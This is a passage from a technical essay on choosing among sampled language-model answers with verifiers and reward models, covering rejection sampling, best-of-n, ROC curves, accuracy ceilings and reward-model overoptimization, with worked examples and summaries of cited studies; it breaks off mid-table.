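Both findings hold if a stronger model's odds of being right grow by a larger factor than f does. f is 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, about 21 times as high. Suppose a weak model with an f of 1.5% is right on 10% of tries, and the tests accept every correct program. A strong model with an f of 31% then has higher precision only if it is right on more than 70% of tries. On HumanEval, the stronger models are generally accurate enough to make up for their higher f.

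On harder tasks the order can reverse. If the strong model is right half the time and the other rates stay the same, its passing programs are correct 76% of the time, compared with 88% for the weak model. With c = 4, which requires 80%, it would be worth sampling from the weak model but not the strong one, even though the strong model is right five times as often. In practice f would probably change with the task too, so the example shows only that a more accurate generator doesn't always give a higher ceiling.

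Part of the rise in f could come from the choice of tasks, since a strong model makes its mistakes mainly on tasks that are hard to solve and perhaps also hard to check. *Variation in Verification* offers some evidence that task difficulty doesn't explain all of it. It measured how often judge models rejected wrong answers on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, and the judges still rejected a smaller share of the stronger generators' wrong answers. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong generators more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

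Changing the cutoff can remove the effect for verifiers that give scores, but not for a fixed set of pass/fail tests, which has no cutoff to change. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from two sizes of Llama-3.1. With one fixed cutoff, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only nine, about what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike.

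The rise in f may also explain why Llama-3.1-70B's precision fell so steeply with extra tries. A strong model solves its easy tasks almost at once, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and its wrong answers on them are more likely to pass. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

A user who switches to a stronger generator should therefore measure f again before setting a limit on tries. Suppose the user keeps an old estimate of 1.5% when the true rate for the new model is 31%. On a task that the new model solves 10% of the time, the user would calculate that 88% of passing programs are correct, when the true figure is 26%. At c = 4, the mistaken figure would be high enough to justify unlimited sampling.

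## Setting the threshold when the verifier gives scores

A fixed test suite has one pair of error rates, t and f, but a judge model that marks answers out of ten has a different pair for each *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a pass. The user therefore also has to choose a threshold. Raising it rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of tries (p = 0.1), and a judge grades each answer low, medium or high. Among correct answers, 20% are graded low, 50% medium and 30% high. Among wrong answers, the shares are 80%, 17% and 3%. The user can accept answers graded medium or high, or only those graded high.

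| Threshold | t | f | t/f | Ceiling | Average samples per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (medium or high) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3.8 |
| Strict (high only) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 17.5 |

The strict threshold rejects most of the correct answers, but its ceiling is much higher because the ceiling depends on the ratio t/f. It also needs more than four times as many samples. If the user gives up after a fixed number of tries, the lenient threshold produces more correct answers up to 14 tries, and the strict one produces more from 15 onwards. The strict threshold becomes more attractive when wrong answers do harm. If one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the lenient threshold's precision is below break-even, so it loses value at any number of tries.

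A common way to set the threshold is to maximise t − f, known as Youden's index. Here that favours the lenient threshold, whose index is 0.6 against 0.27 for the strict one, even though the strict threshold is better for a user who wants accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited tries, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is (1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(t − f)), where s is again the chance that a single sample passes. For a given p, the shortfall therefore depends on the index divided by s. The strict threshold has the lower index, but it cuts s from 0.26 to 0.057, so this ratio rises from 2.3 to 4.7 and the shortfall gets smaller.

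The user has to estimate these rates from answers whose correctness is known, and the highest and lowest scores matter most. For example, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used 100 valid proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, to set a threshold meant to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, with 90% confidence. When the score was the number of judge votes against a proof, out of 16, at least two of the valid proofs received all 16, so the threshold had to be above 16 and the verifier rejected nothing. A second method had judges propose specific errors and then vote on each one. With its own calibrated threshold, it rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs in the test set and 2 of 50 valid ones.

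### The ROC curve

A graph of t against f for every possible threshold is called an *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. At a threshold above every score, the verifier accepts nothing, so the curve starts at the origin. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right until the verifier accepts everything, at t = 1 and f = 1. Random scores give a diagonal line. A perfect verifier's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

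A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has slope t/f, so a steeper line means a higher ceiling. The curve in the example has three straight pieces, and their slopes of 10, 2.9 and 0.25 are the likelihood ratios of the three grades. A correct answer is ten times as likely as a wrong one to get a high grade, but only a quarter as likely to get a low one. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) proves that the slope equals the likelihood ratio for any *concave* curve, which is one that never gets steeper from left to right. On such a curve, a higher score is never weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

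Dorner and colleagues (accepted at ICLR 2026) prove that for a single task, p and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n. Two verifiers with different designs therefore give the same accuracy if their curves match. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect accuracy.

The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect verifier. For two samples, it is all the user needs. Best-of-2 succeeds if both answers are correct, or if one is correct and the verifier scores it higher, so

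accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

With p = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.8, choosing the higher-scoring of two samples gives a correct answer with probability 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.8, or 15.4%. A single sample is correct 10% of the time, and choosing between two with a perfect verifier would give 19%.

The AUROC has to be measured within tasks, because best-of-n only chooses among answers to the same task. Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 for a judge of software repairs on SWE-bench Verified when he pooled the scores from all tasks, but 0.75 within tasks. The judge gave higher scores to answers on easier tasks, where more answers were correct, so the pooled AUROC overstated how well it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones within a task.

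For larger n, the shape of the curve matters as well as its area. Best-of-n fails when a wrong answer outscores the other n − 1 answers. Set the threshold at the score of one wrong answer, and let f and t(f) be the shares of wrong and correct answers above it. Another answer scores below it with probability

ψ(f) = p(1 − t(f)) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

All n − 1 others score below it with probability ψ(f)^(n − 1). Any of the n answers could be this winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. A random wrong answer is equally likely to have any rank among wrong answers, so f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over f gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues prove:

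accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(n − 1) df

With a perfect verifier, this reduces to coverage. With a few grades, the integral becomes a short sum, which *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* derives directly. The sum weights each grade's precision by the chance that it is the best grade in the batch. For the three-grade judge, accuracy is 0.526 − 0.280 × 0.943^n − 0.219 × 0.74^n, where 0.943 is the chance that an answer does not get a high grade and 0.74 is the chance that it gets a low one.

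### Rejection sampling and best-of-n at equal cost

A fair comparison has to use the average number of samples that rejection sampling draws, as the table does for the three-grade judge. Where neither threshold gives the required average, the user also accepts a random fraction of samples at the next grade down.

| Samples (average, for rejection sampling) | Best-of-n | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
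| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 36.0% | 40.6% |
| 18 | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| No limit | 52.6% | 52.6% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when both methods draw the same average number of samples, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-n whenever the curve is concave. In best-of-n, a wrong answer is selected only if it scores higher than the other n − 1 answers. The highest of those other scores acts as a threshold that varies randomly from batch to batch and rejects, on average, a share (n − 1)/n of answers. Rejection sampling with an average of n samples uses a fixed threshold that rejects the same share. On a concave curve, a varying threshold lets through at least as many wrong answers as a fixed one with the same average rejection rate.

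With more and more samples, both methods end up choosing only from the very top of the score range. The lines from the origin to the points on the curve then approach the slope of the curve at the origin itself, so both methods have the same limit:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × slope at the origin

In the example, the slope is 10 and the ceiling is 52.6%. Accuracy at small budgets depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier rejects only the lowest-scoring answers. If the curve is flat there, nearly all of those answers are wrong, and accuracy rises quickly at first.

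With rejection sampling, the user controls the number of samples only indirectly, through the threshold, and cannot easily draw them in parallel. The strict threshold in the example takes 17.5 samples on average, but about one search in 19 needs more than 50. Dorner and colleagues suggest looking for hybrids of rejection sampling and best-of-n. A simple hybrid draws up to 25 answers, stopping at the first high grade, and returns the best-graded answer if there is none. For the three-grade judge, this has the same accuracy as best-of-25, 46.2%, but uses 13.5 samples on average.

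Mukherjee and colleagues call the procedure in the table "accept-if-correct" and use "rejection sampling" for a different algorithm, which sometimes keeps an answer that the verifier rejected. They recommend this algorithm when selected answers must stay close to the generator's usual output, and best-of-n methods when the answers may differ a lot from it. Because the algorithms differ, the two results about which method is better are compatible.

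The ceiling may also apply to training. A developer can reward a model each time the verifier accepts its answer and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling from the original model. They cautiously suggest that models trained this way might therefore have the same limit on accuracy. The proof describes the ideal result of training, which a real run may not reach.

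### When an imperfect verifier has no ceiling below 100%

If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, because one of these answers will eventually turn up. The ROC curve in this case starts above the origin. The limit is the same even if the verifier is poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones at every lower score.

Accuracy also approaches 100% if precision keeps rising towards certainty at higher and higher scores. The standard example is two normal distributions with equal variance, one for the scores of correct answers and one for wrong answers. If the average correct answer scores 1.19 standard deviations higher than the average wrong one, the AUROC is 0.8. Each further standard deviation in an answer's score then multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 3.3, without limit. The curve becomes infinitely steep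 at the origin, so there is no ceiling below 100%. With p = 0.1, however, the climb is slow:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average wrong answer | Accuracy of rejection sampling | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 24 |
| 3 | 74% | 211 |
| 4 | 90% | 3,600 |
| 5 | 96% | 139,000 |

Even a few convincing mistakes bring back the ceiling. Suppose the verifier scores one wrong answer in a hundred as if it were correct. However high the threshold, a correct answer is then less than 100 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, and the ceiling is 91.7%. The AUROC falls only from 0.800 to 0.797. For scores on a continuous scale, Iyengar proves that the limit is again the precision at the top of the range.

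A judge that marks out of ten therefore has a ceiling below 100% if any wrong answer can get a ten. Averaging several marks makes the scale finer, and five tens may be a more reliable sign of a correct answer than one. Averaging helps only if the wrong answers that can get a ten don't get it every time.

### When more samples lower accuracy

If the curve is concave, neither method's accuracy falls as the number of samples grows. A fall requires a non-concave curve, where some higher scores are less trustworthy than lower ones. (This holds for answers that are simply right or wrong, and does not cover reward models that score graded quality.)

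Suppose we add a fourth grade, "perfect", to the three-grade judge, and 0.5% of wrong answers move up to it from the high grade. No correct answer receives it. Best-of-n accuracy now peaks at 44.7% with 37 samples. It drops to 36% with 100 samples and to 9% with 400, slightly worse than a single unchecked answer. Larger batches are more likely to contain a wrong answer graded "perfect", which the verifier always picks. A user who knew about the flaw could discard every answer with a perfect grade, and the ceiling would then be 57%.

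Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of such a decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI study that introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write solutions, drew 100 solutions for each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a verifier of the same size to predict these labels. Accuracy on the test problems improved as the verifier ranked up to 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall as it ranked more.

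Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". That agrees with the later theory. Unless the decline was noise, the verifier's curve must have been non-concave on at least some problems. The number 400 is specific to that generator and verifier and is no guide for current models. Selection was still useful despite the decline, since with 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

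The study also found that taking a vote among the final answers of the highest-ranked solutions was a partial remedy. With 100 solutions, it was best to count only the top three to five, and with 3,200, about the top 30. A single wrong solution with a very high score can win best-of-n, but in a vote it loses to several correct solutions that agree.

*V-STaR* (2024) reports a milder effect with verifiers trained on a model's own correct and incorrect solutions. On GSM8K, its main verifier was far better than majority voting with up to 64 candidates, but its lead shrank slightly beyond that. An alternative verifier, trained more conventionally on the same data, stopped using additional candidates effectively after four. A shrinking lead over voting is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy, because voting also improves with more candidates.

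### The GSM8K and MATH-500 experiments

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory using open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer step by step and then scored it from 0 to 10. In most experiments, the researchers averaged five such scores.

They drew and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions. They estimated the ROC curves from these answers and calculated the accuracy that the formulas predict, which closely matched the accuracy of simulated selection from the same answers. For one question, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, the error stayed below one percentage point, and rejection sampling beat best-of-n throughout even though one verifier's curve was not fully concave. Because they used the same answers to estimate the curves and test the predictions, the match confirms the formulas but does not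 show how well a curve from one set of answers would predict results on another.

Results on another question fit the theory's prediction that small trials can mislead. With answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to three samples. Beyond that, their accuracies diverged, as expected from their different slopes near the origin.

The researchers then ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 tries and counted a task with no accepted answer as a failure. On both test sets, rejection sampling did better for the same average number of samples, but best-of-n caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed the same at small budgets but noticeably differently at larger ones. The proofs cover one question at a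 time, so these results are separate evidence that the pattern can hold when averaged over questions of different difficulty.

### What ten samples leave unknown

The proof that small trials cannot predict large ones uses the fact that a small batch rarely contains an answer from the very top of the score range. Dorner and colleagues take any verifier with a ceiling below 100% and change its curve only where f is below a tiny value δ. For batches of n answers, this changes accuracy by at most about 2n(1 − p)δ, which is too small to notice if δ is small enough. But the limit as n grows depends only on that part of the curve. Accuracy eventually reaches 100% if the changed part is flat and above zero, and falls to zero if t is zero there.

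Only a small change separates the "flawed" three-grade judge in the table from the "flawless" one. The flawed judge, described above, gives an extra top grade to 0.5% of wrong answers and no correct ones. The flawless judge gives it to 5% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Both give the extra grade to about one answer in 200.

| Samples (n) | Flawless top grade | Original judge | Flawed top grade |
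|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 36.5% | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 68.5% | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 52.6% | 0.6% |

An evaluator who tests ten samples on each of 100 such tasks would measure an accuracy of about 36% in all three cases, with a standard error of nearly five percentage points. That result is almost no help in predicting the accuracy for a user who draws a thousand samples. The early trend can even be misleading. In a simulation by Dorner and colleagues, the verifier whose accuracy rose faster at first ended up well below the other.

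If the evaluator has good reason to think the curve is concave, they can treat the ten-sample accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy for larger batches. It gives no useful upper bound, because a concave curve can be steep enough near the origin for accuracy to reach 100%. Coverage is always an upper bound, but with p = 0.1 it exceeds 99.99% at 100 samples.

These results rule out a guarantee based on accuracy alone, but not forecasts that also use the verifier's error rates and assume that its behaviour is regular. Iyengar made such forecasts from labelled pilots of 8 to 64 samples per task. For CodeContests programs selected by the public tests, the forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 2.1 percentage points on average. The method did worse when the highest score decided the winner. For software repairs on SWE-bench Verified, it used pilots of two to six attempts to forecast results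 for up to 16, with an average error of 3.3 points. Extending the accuracy curve with a power law reduced the error to 1.6 points. The power law did respectably, but 16 attempts are too few to test what happens at the very highest scores.

The evaluator can learn more from the same data by looking at the scores. One hundred tasks with ten samples each give 1,000 answers, and with either altered judge about five of them would have the extra top grade. Checking those five by hand would show whether they are all correct or all wrong, which the accuracy figures could not reveal. Real tasks differ, so a handful of top answers from many tasks is only a warning sign. To estimate accuracy at n = 100 for a particular task, the evaluator needs answers from roughly the top 1% of that task's scores, which takes many hundreds of samples. Drawing 1,000 answers on each of a few tasks is often better than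 drawing ten on each of several hundred, because the evaluator can then use the stored answers to simulate batches of any size up to a few hundred.

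## Stopping before a reward model is overoptimized

Many answers, such as summaries and advice, are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Users often choose among them with a reward model, whose score is the *proxy reward*. The quality the user actually wants is the *gold reward*. *Overoptimization* is selecting so hard on the proxy reward that the gold reward falls. Similarly, with right-or-wrong answers, accuracy falls as n grows if the highest scores are less trustworthy than slightly lower ones. Overoptimization is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

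### The normal selection model

Suppose that, for one prompt, the scores and the true quality of the generator's answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. If e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, best-of-n therefore gives

expected gain in quality = ρ × e(n)

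| Samples (n) | e(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 | Samples a perfect verifier needs to match ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 23 |

A reward model with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half of the possible gain at every n. With 10,000 samples, it achieves the same gain as a perfect verifier with 23. A reward model with a correlation of 0.8 gains more from 100 samples than the original does from 10,000.

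Returns diminish because e(n) grows only about as fast as the square root of log n. Going from 10 to 100 samples adds 0.97 to e(n), while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. But the total gain never falls, because expected quality rises linearly with the score, so a higher-scoring winner is better on average.

The gap between the winner's score and its quality does grow with the number of samples. Suppose the score equals the quality plus independent noise with three times the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality. The winner of 100 samples then scores about 5.0 standard deviations of quality above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and noise are both normal, the gold reward (quality) rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy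 reward (score). The fraction is the variance of the quality divided by the total variance, which is a quarter in this example.

### What makes quality fall

One possible cause of a decline is that the error in the score has a heavier tail than quality does. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When such an error is added to a quality with a lighter tail, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, so it provides very little information about quality.

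*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only answers that score above a threshold. If error and quality are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the generator's average without selection as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

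Neither theorem is stated for best-of-n, but both carry over to it when scores don't tie. As with right-or-wrong answers, the best of the other n − 1 scores acts as a random threshold for the winner. As n grows, this threshold rises above every fixed level, so the winner's average quality approaches the same limit. Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-n only by simulation, with batches of up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normally distributed, quality kept rising. When it followed one of three moderately heavy-tailed distributions, quality peaked in all six cases, five of them at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples. When the error was extremely heavy-tailed, selection never improved quality.

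Actual reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens each. They also had the larger one score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. However, they did not measure the errors themselves, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

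Light tails prevent a decline only if the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 0.87, but one that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 0.29. A truly excellent answer scoring 4 is so rare that the score more often belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error. (The paper gives the limit at extreme scores as zero. It is in fact 1, though expected quality climbs back towards it very slowly.)

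In practice, the dependence between error and quality probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. The longest of ten samples may well be the most thorough, but the longest of ten thousand may just ramble. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to be the main cause of the declines they measured, and Kwa and colleagues also attribute those declines to the dependence. Neither study isolated the cause by experiment.

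### The 2022 experiments

Measuring a decline requires many gold rewards, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They labelled whichever answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers selected answers with each proxy and recorded the average score that the gold model gave to the selected answers.

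The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues quantified the amount of selection with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

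For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n if no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n − 1), whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For winners, log u averages −1/n, so

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This is 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the measured gain in gold reward followed

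gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The square root is a natural scale, because in the normal model e(n) is close to 1.3d for any n from 2 to 10,000. The normal model therefore predicts a nearly straight line with a slope of about 1.3ρ. The α term corresponds to this line, and the β term describes how far the real curve bends below it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment again with up to 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

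Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and the gold reward declined less with larger proxies. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller generator's.

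These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. At 30,000 samples the winner was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. (A person would not, which shows the weakness of using a model as the gold standard.)

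The setup leaves out any difference between what the gold model prefers and what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared blind spots. The prompts came from a single collection. The values of α and β are specific to GPT-3-era models and are of no use for choosing n today, but the shape of the curve is more likely to carry over.

### Turning the peak into a sample count

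The gain d(α − βd) stops rising where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak is therefore at

d = α/(2β)

and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height, but that is the location.) To turn this into a number of samples, square d to get the divergence and solve log n − (n − 1)/n = d². Except at very small n, the solution is close to

n = e^(d² + 1)

For a hypothetical reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the divergence is 4. Best-of-n reaches that divergence with 147 samples.

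| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Thirty samples give the same gain as a thousand with 3% of the computation, and ten give 83% of the maximum gain. A user who is unsure where the gain peaks should stop early, because stopping too late loses as much quality as stopping too early and uses far more computation.

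To estimate α and β, the user measures the gain at several values of n and divides each gain by its d. Under the formula, the results lie on a straight line in d with intercept α and slope −β. The estimated peak is very sensitive to measurement error, because the sample count depends exponentially on d². In the example, suppose the user measures the gain at 10 samples exactly but misjudges the gain at 100 samples by about 5%. The estimated peak is then about 76 samples if the measurement was too low and about 440 if it was too high. But the curve is so flat near its peak that either choice loses less than 2% of the gain.

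The measurements need gold rewards, usually from people, but not for every answer. If a user stores N answers to a prompt and ranks them by proxy reward from 1 (lowest) to N, best-of-n selects the answer ranked i from a random batch of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. Weighting each gold reward by this probability and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold reward from best-of-n, for any n up to N. With 1,000 stored answers and n = 100, the top 44 have about 99% of the total weight, so people can grade those and only a small random sample of the rest. The sample is needed to estimate the generator's average quality, which is the baseline for measuring the gain.

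A divergence that is safe for best-of-n may not be safe for another method. Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on the same proxies, and those models needed a much larger divergence both to improve and to decline. However, Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, because it gives extreme answers only very rarely. Its gold reward may be no better than before training.

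### How much selection the preference data can support

The height of the peak depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study from September 2026, relate the gain to the number of preference comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. They propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

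where K is the largest divergence the user allows. Whichever of data and selection is scarcer sets the limit.

In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Comparing M pairs involves at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the other answers, so the best any selector can do is find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). By a separate argument, the gain is also at most σ√(2K). They construct a set of comparisons and a selector that come within a constant factor of the combined limit, even when the comparisons are noisy.

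In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model for the gold rewards and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user requests, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n, with up to 8,192 samples, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

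For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten training sizes. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%, so the data clearly rule out growth that fast. The case for √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because log M explained 99.0% and the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better in tests on noiseless comparisons. When the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels, the fit for best-of-n fell to between 95% and 96%, and log M did very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

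The user has to multiply the amount of data to get a fixed gain. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 1,200 takes 600 more comparisons. Doubling it from 300,000 to 600,000 takes 300,000 more, but increases √(log M) by only about 72% as much.

The 2022 formula describes how the gain changes with n for one reward model, and the 2026 formula describes how high the peak can be for a given amount of data, so they are compatible. But the newer theory doesn't explain why gold reward declines after the peak. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data, and is therefore right on average about the answers it selects. With such a proxy, samples beyond the useful number are wasted but do no harm. With real proxies, extra samples do lower the gold reward, because these proxies are not ideal summaries of their data.

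The theory also doesn't give a usable sample count. Aouad and colleagues advise scaling the divergence budget with log(pM), but their upper limit levels off at a divergence of log(1 + 2pM) and their lower limit at log(p√(2M)). With M = 300,000 and every answer suitable for every prompt (p = 1), best-of-n reaches the lower divergence with about 2,100 samples and the higher one with about 1.6 million. Users have no obvious way to measure p.

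The experiments also have gaps. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger training sets covered more prompts, and the experiments can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The researchers used gold rewards to find each peak, which a user would have to pay for. They did not test human preferences or train any generator against the proxies. The assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed is an idealization. For four prompts they examined, the distributions all had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, but the formula still fitted.

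### Randomised and pessimistic selection

Stopping early limits overoptimization, but it can also miss good answers that more samples would have produced. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* whether a better selection rule could use a large batch safely. They define ε as the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the generator without selection. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n. The root-mean-square error on the selected answer can therefore be as large as ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.5 at 100 samples and 1, the full width of the scale, at 400.

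Huang and colleagues prove that this worst case can nearly happen. For any large enough n, some combinations of generator and reward model make best-of-n fall short of a good alternative by an amount that grows roughly as ε√n. The other part of the shortfall shrinks with n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. For right-or-wrong answers with single-sample accuracy p, that part shrinks about as fast as e^(−pn), so the best n grows in proportion to (1/p) × log(1/ε). If p = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 92 samples, which is only a rough figure because the theory leaves out constant factors.

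Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives several high-scoring answers a chance of selection. It draws a batch and gives each answer the weight

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/b)

The parameter b controls how cautious the algorithm is, and the algorithm sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1. It then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. For example, suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and b = 0.2. The cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the algorithm picks the top answer 75% of the time and the second-highest 25% of the time. With b = 0.1, it always picks the top answer.

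The weights also limit how much the rule can favour a rare answer. Best-of-n can make an answer n times as likely, but this rule can multiply its probability by at most roughly the range of the scores divided by b, however large the batch. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed b, extra samples can't push the expected quality below a guaranteed level. With the right b, that level is the best possible up to a constant factor. The right b depends on ε, which the user has to estimate.

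They tested the rule with four reward models on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with generating a single answer, for batches of up to 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 | +3.3 ± 4.0 | +3.4 ± 3.8 |
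| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 | +15.4 ± 4.3 | +18.4 ± 4.0 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 | +41.7 ± 4.4 | +41.5 ± 4.3 |
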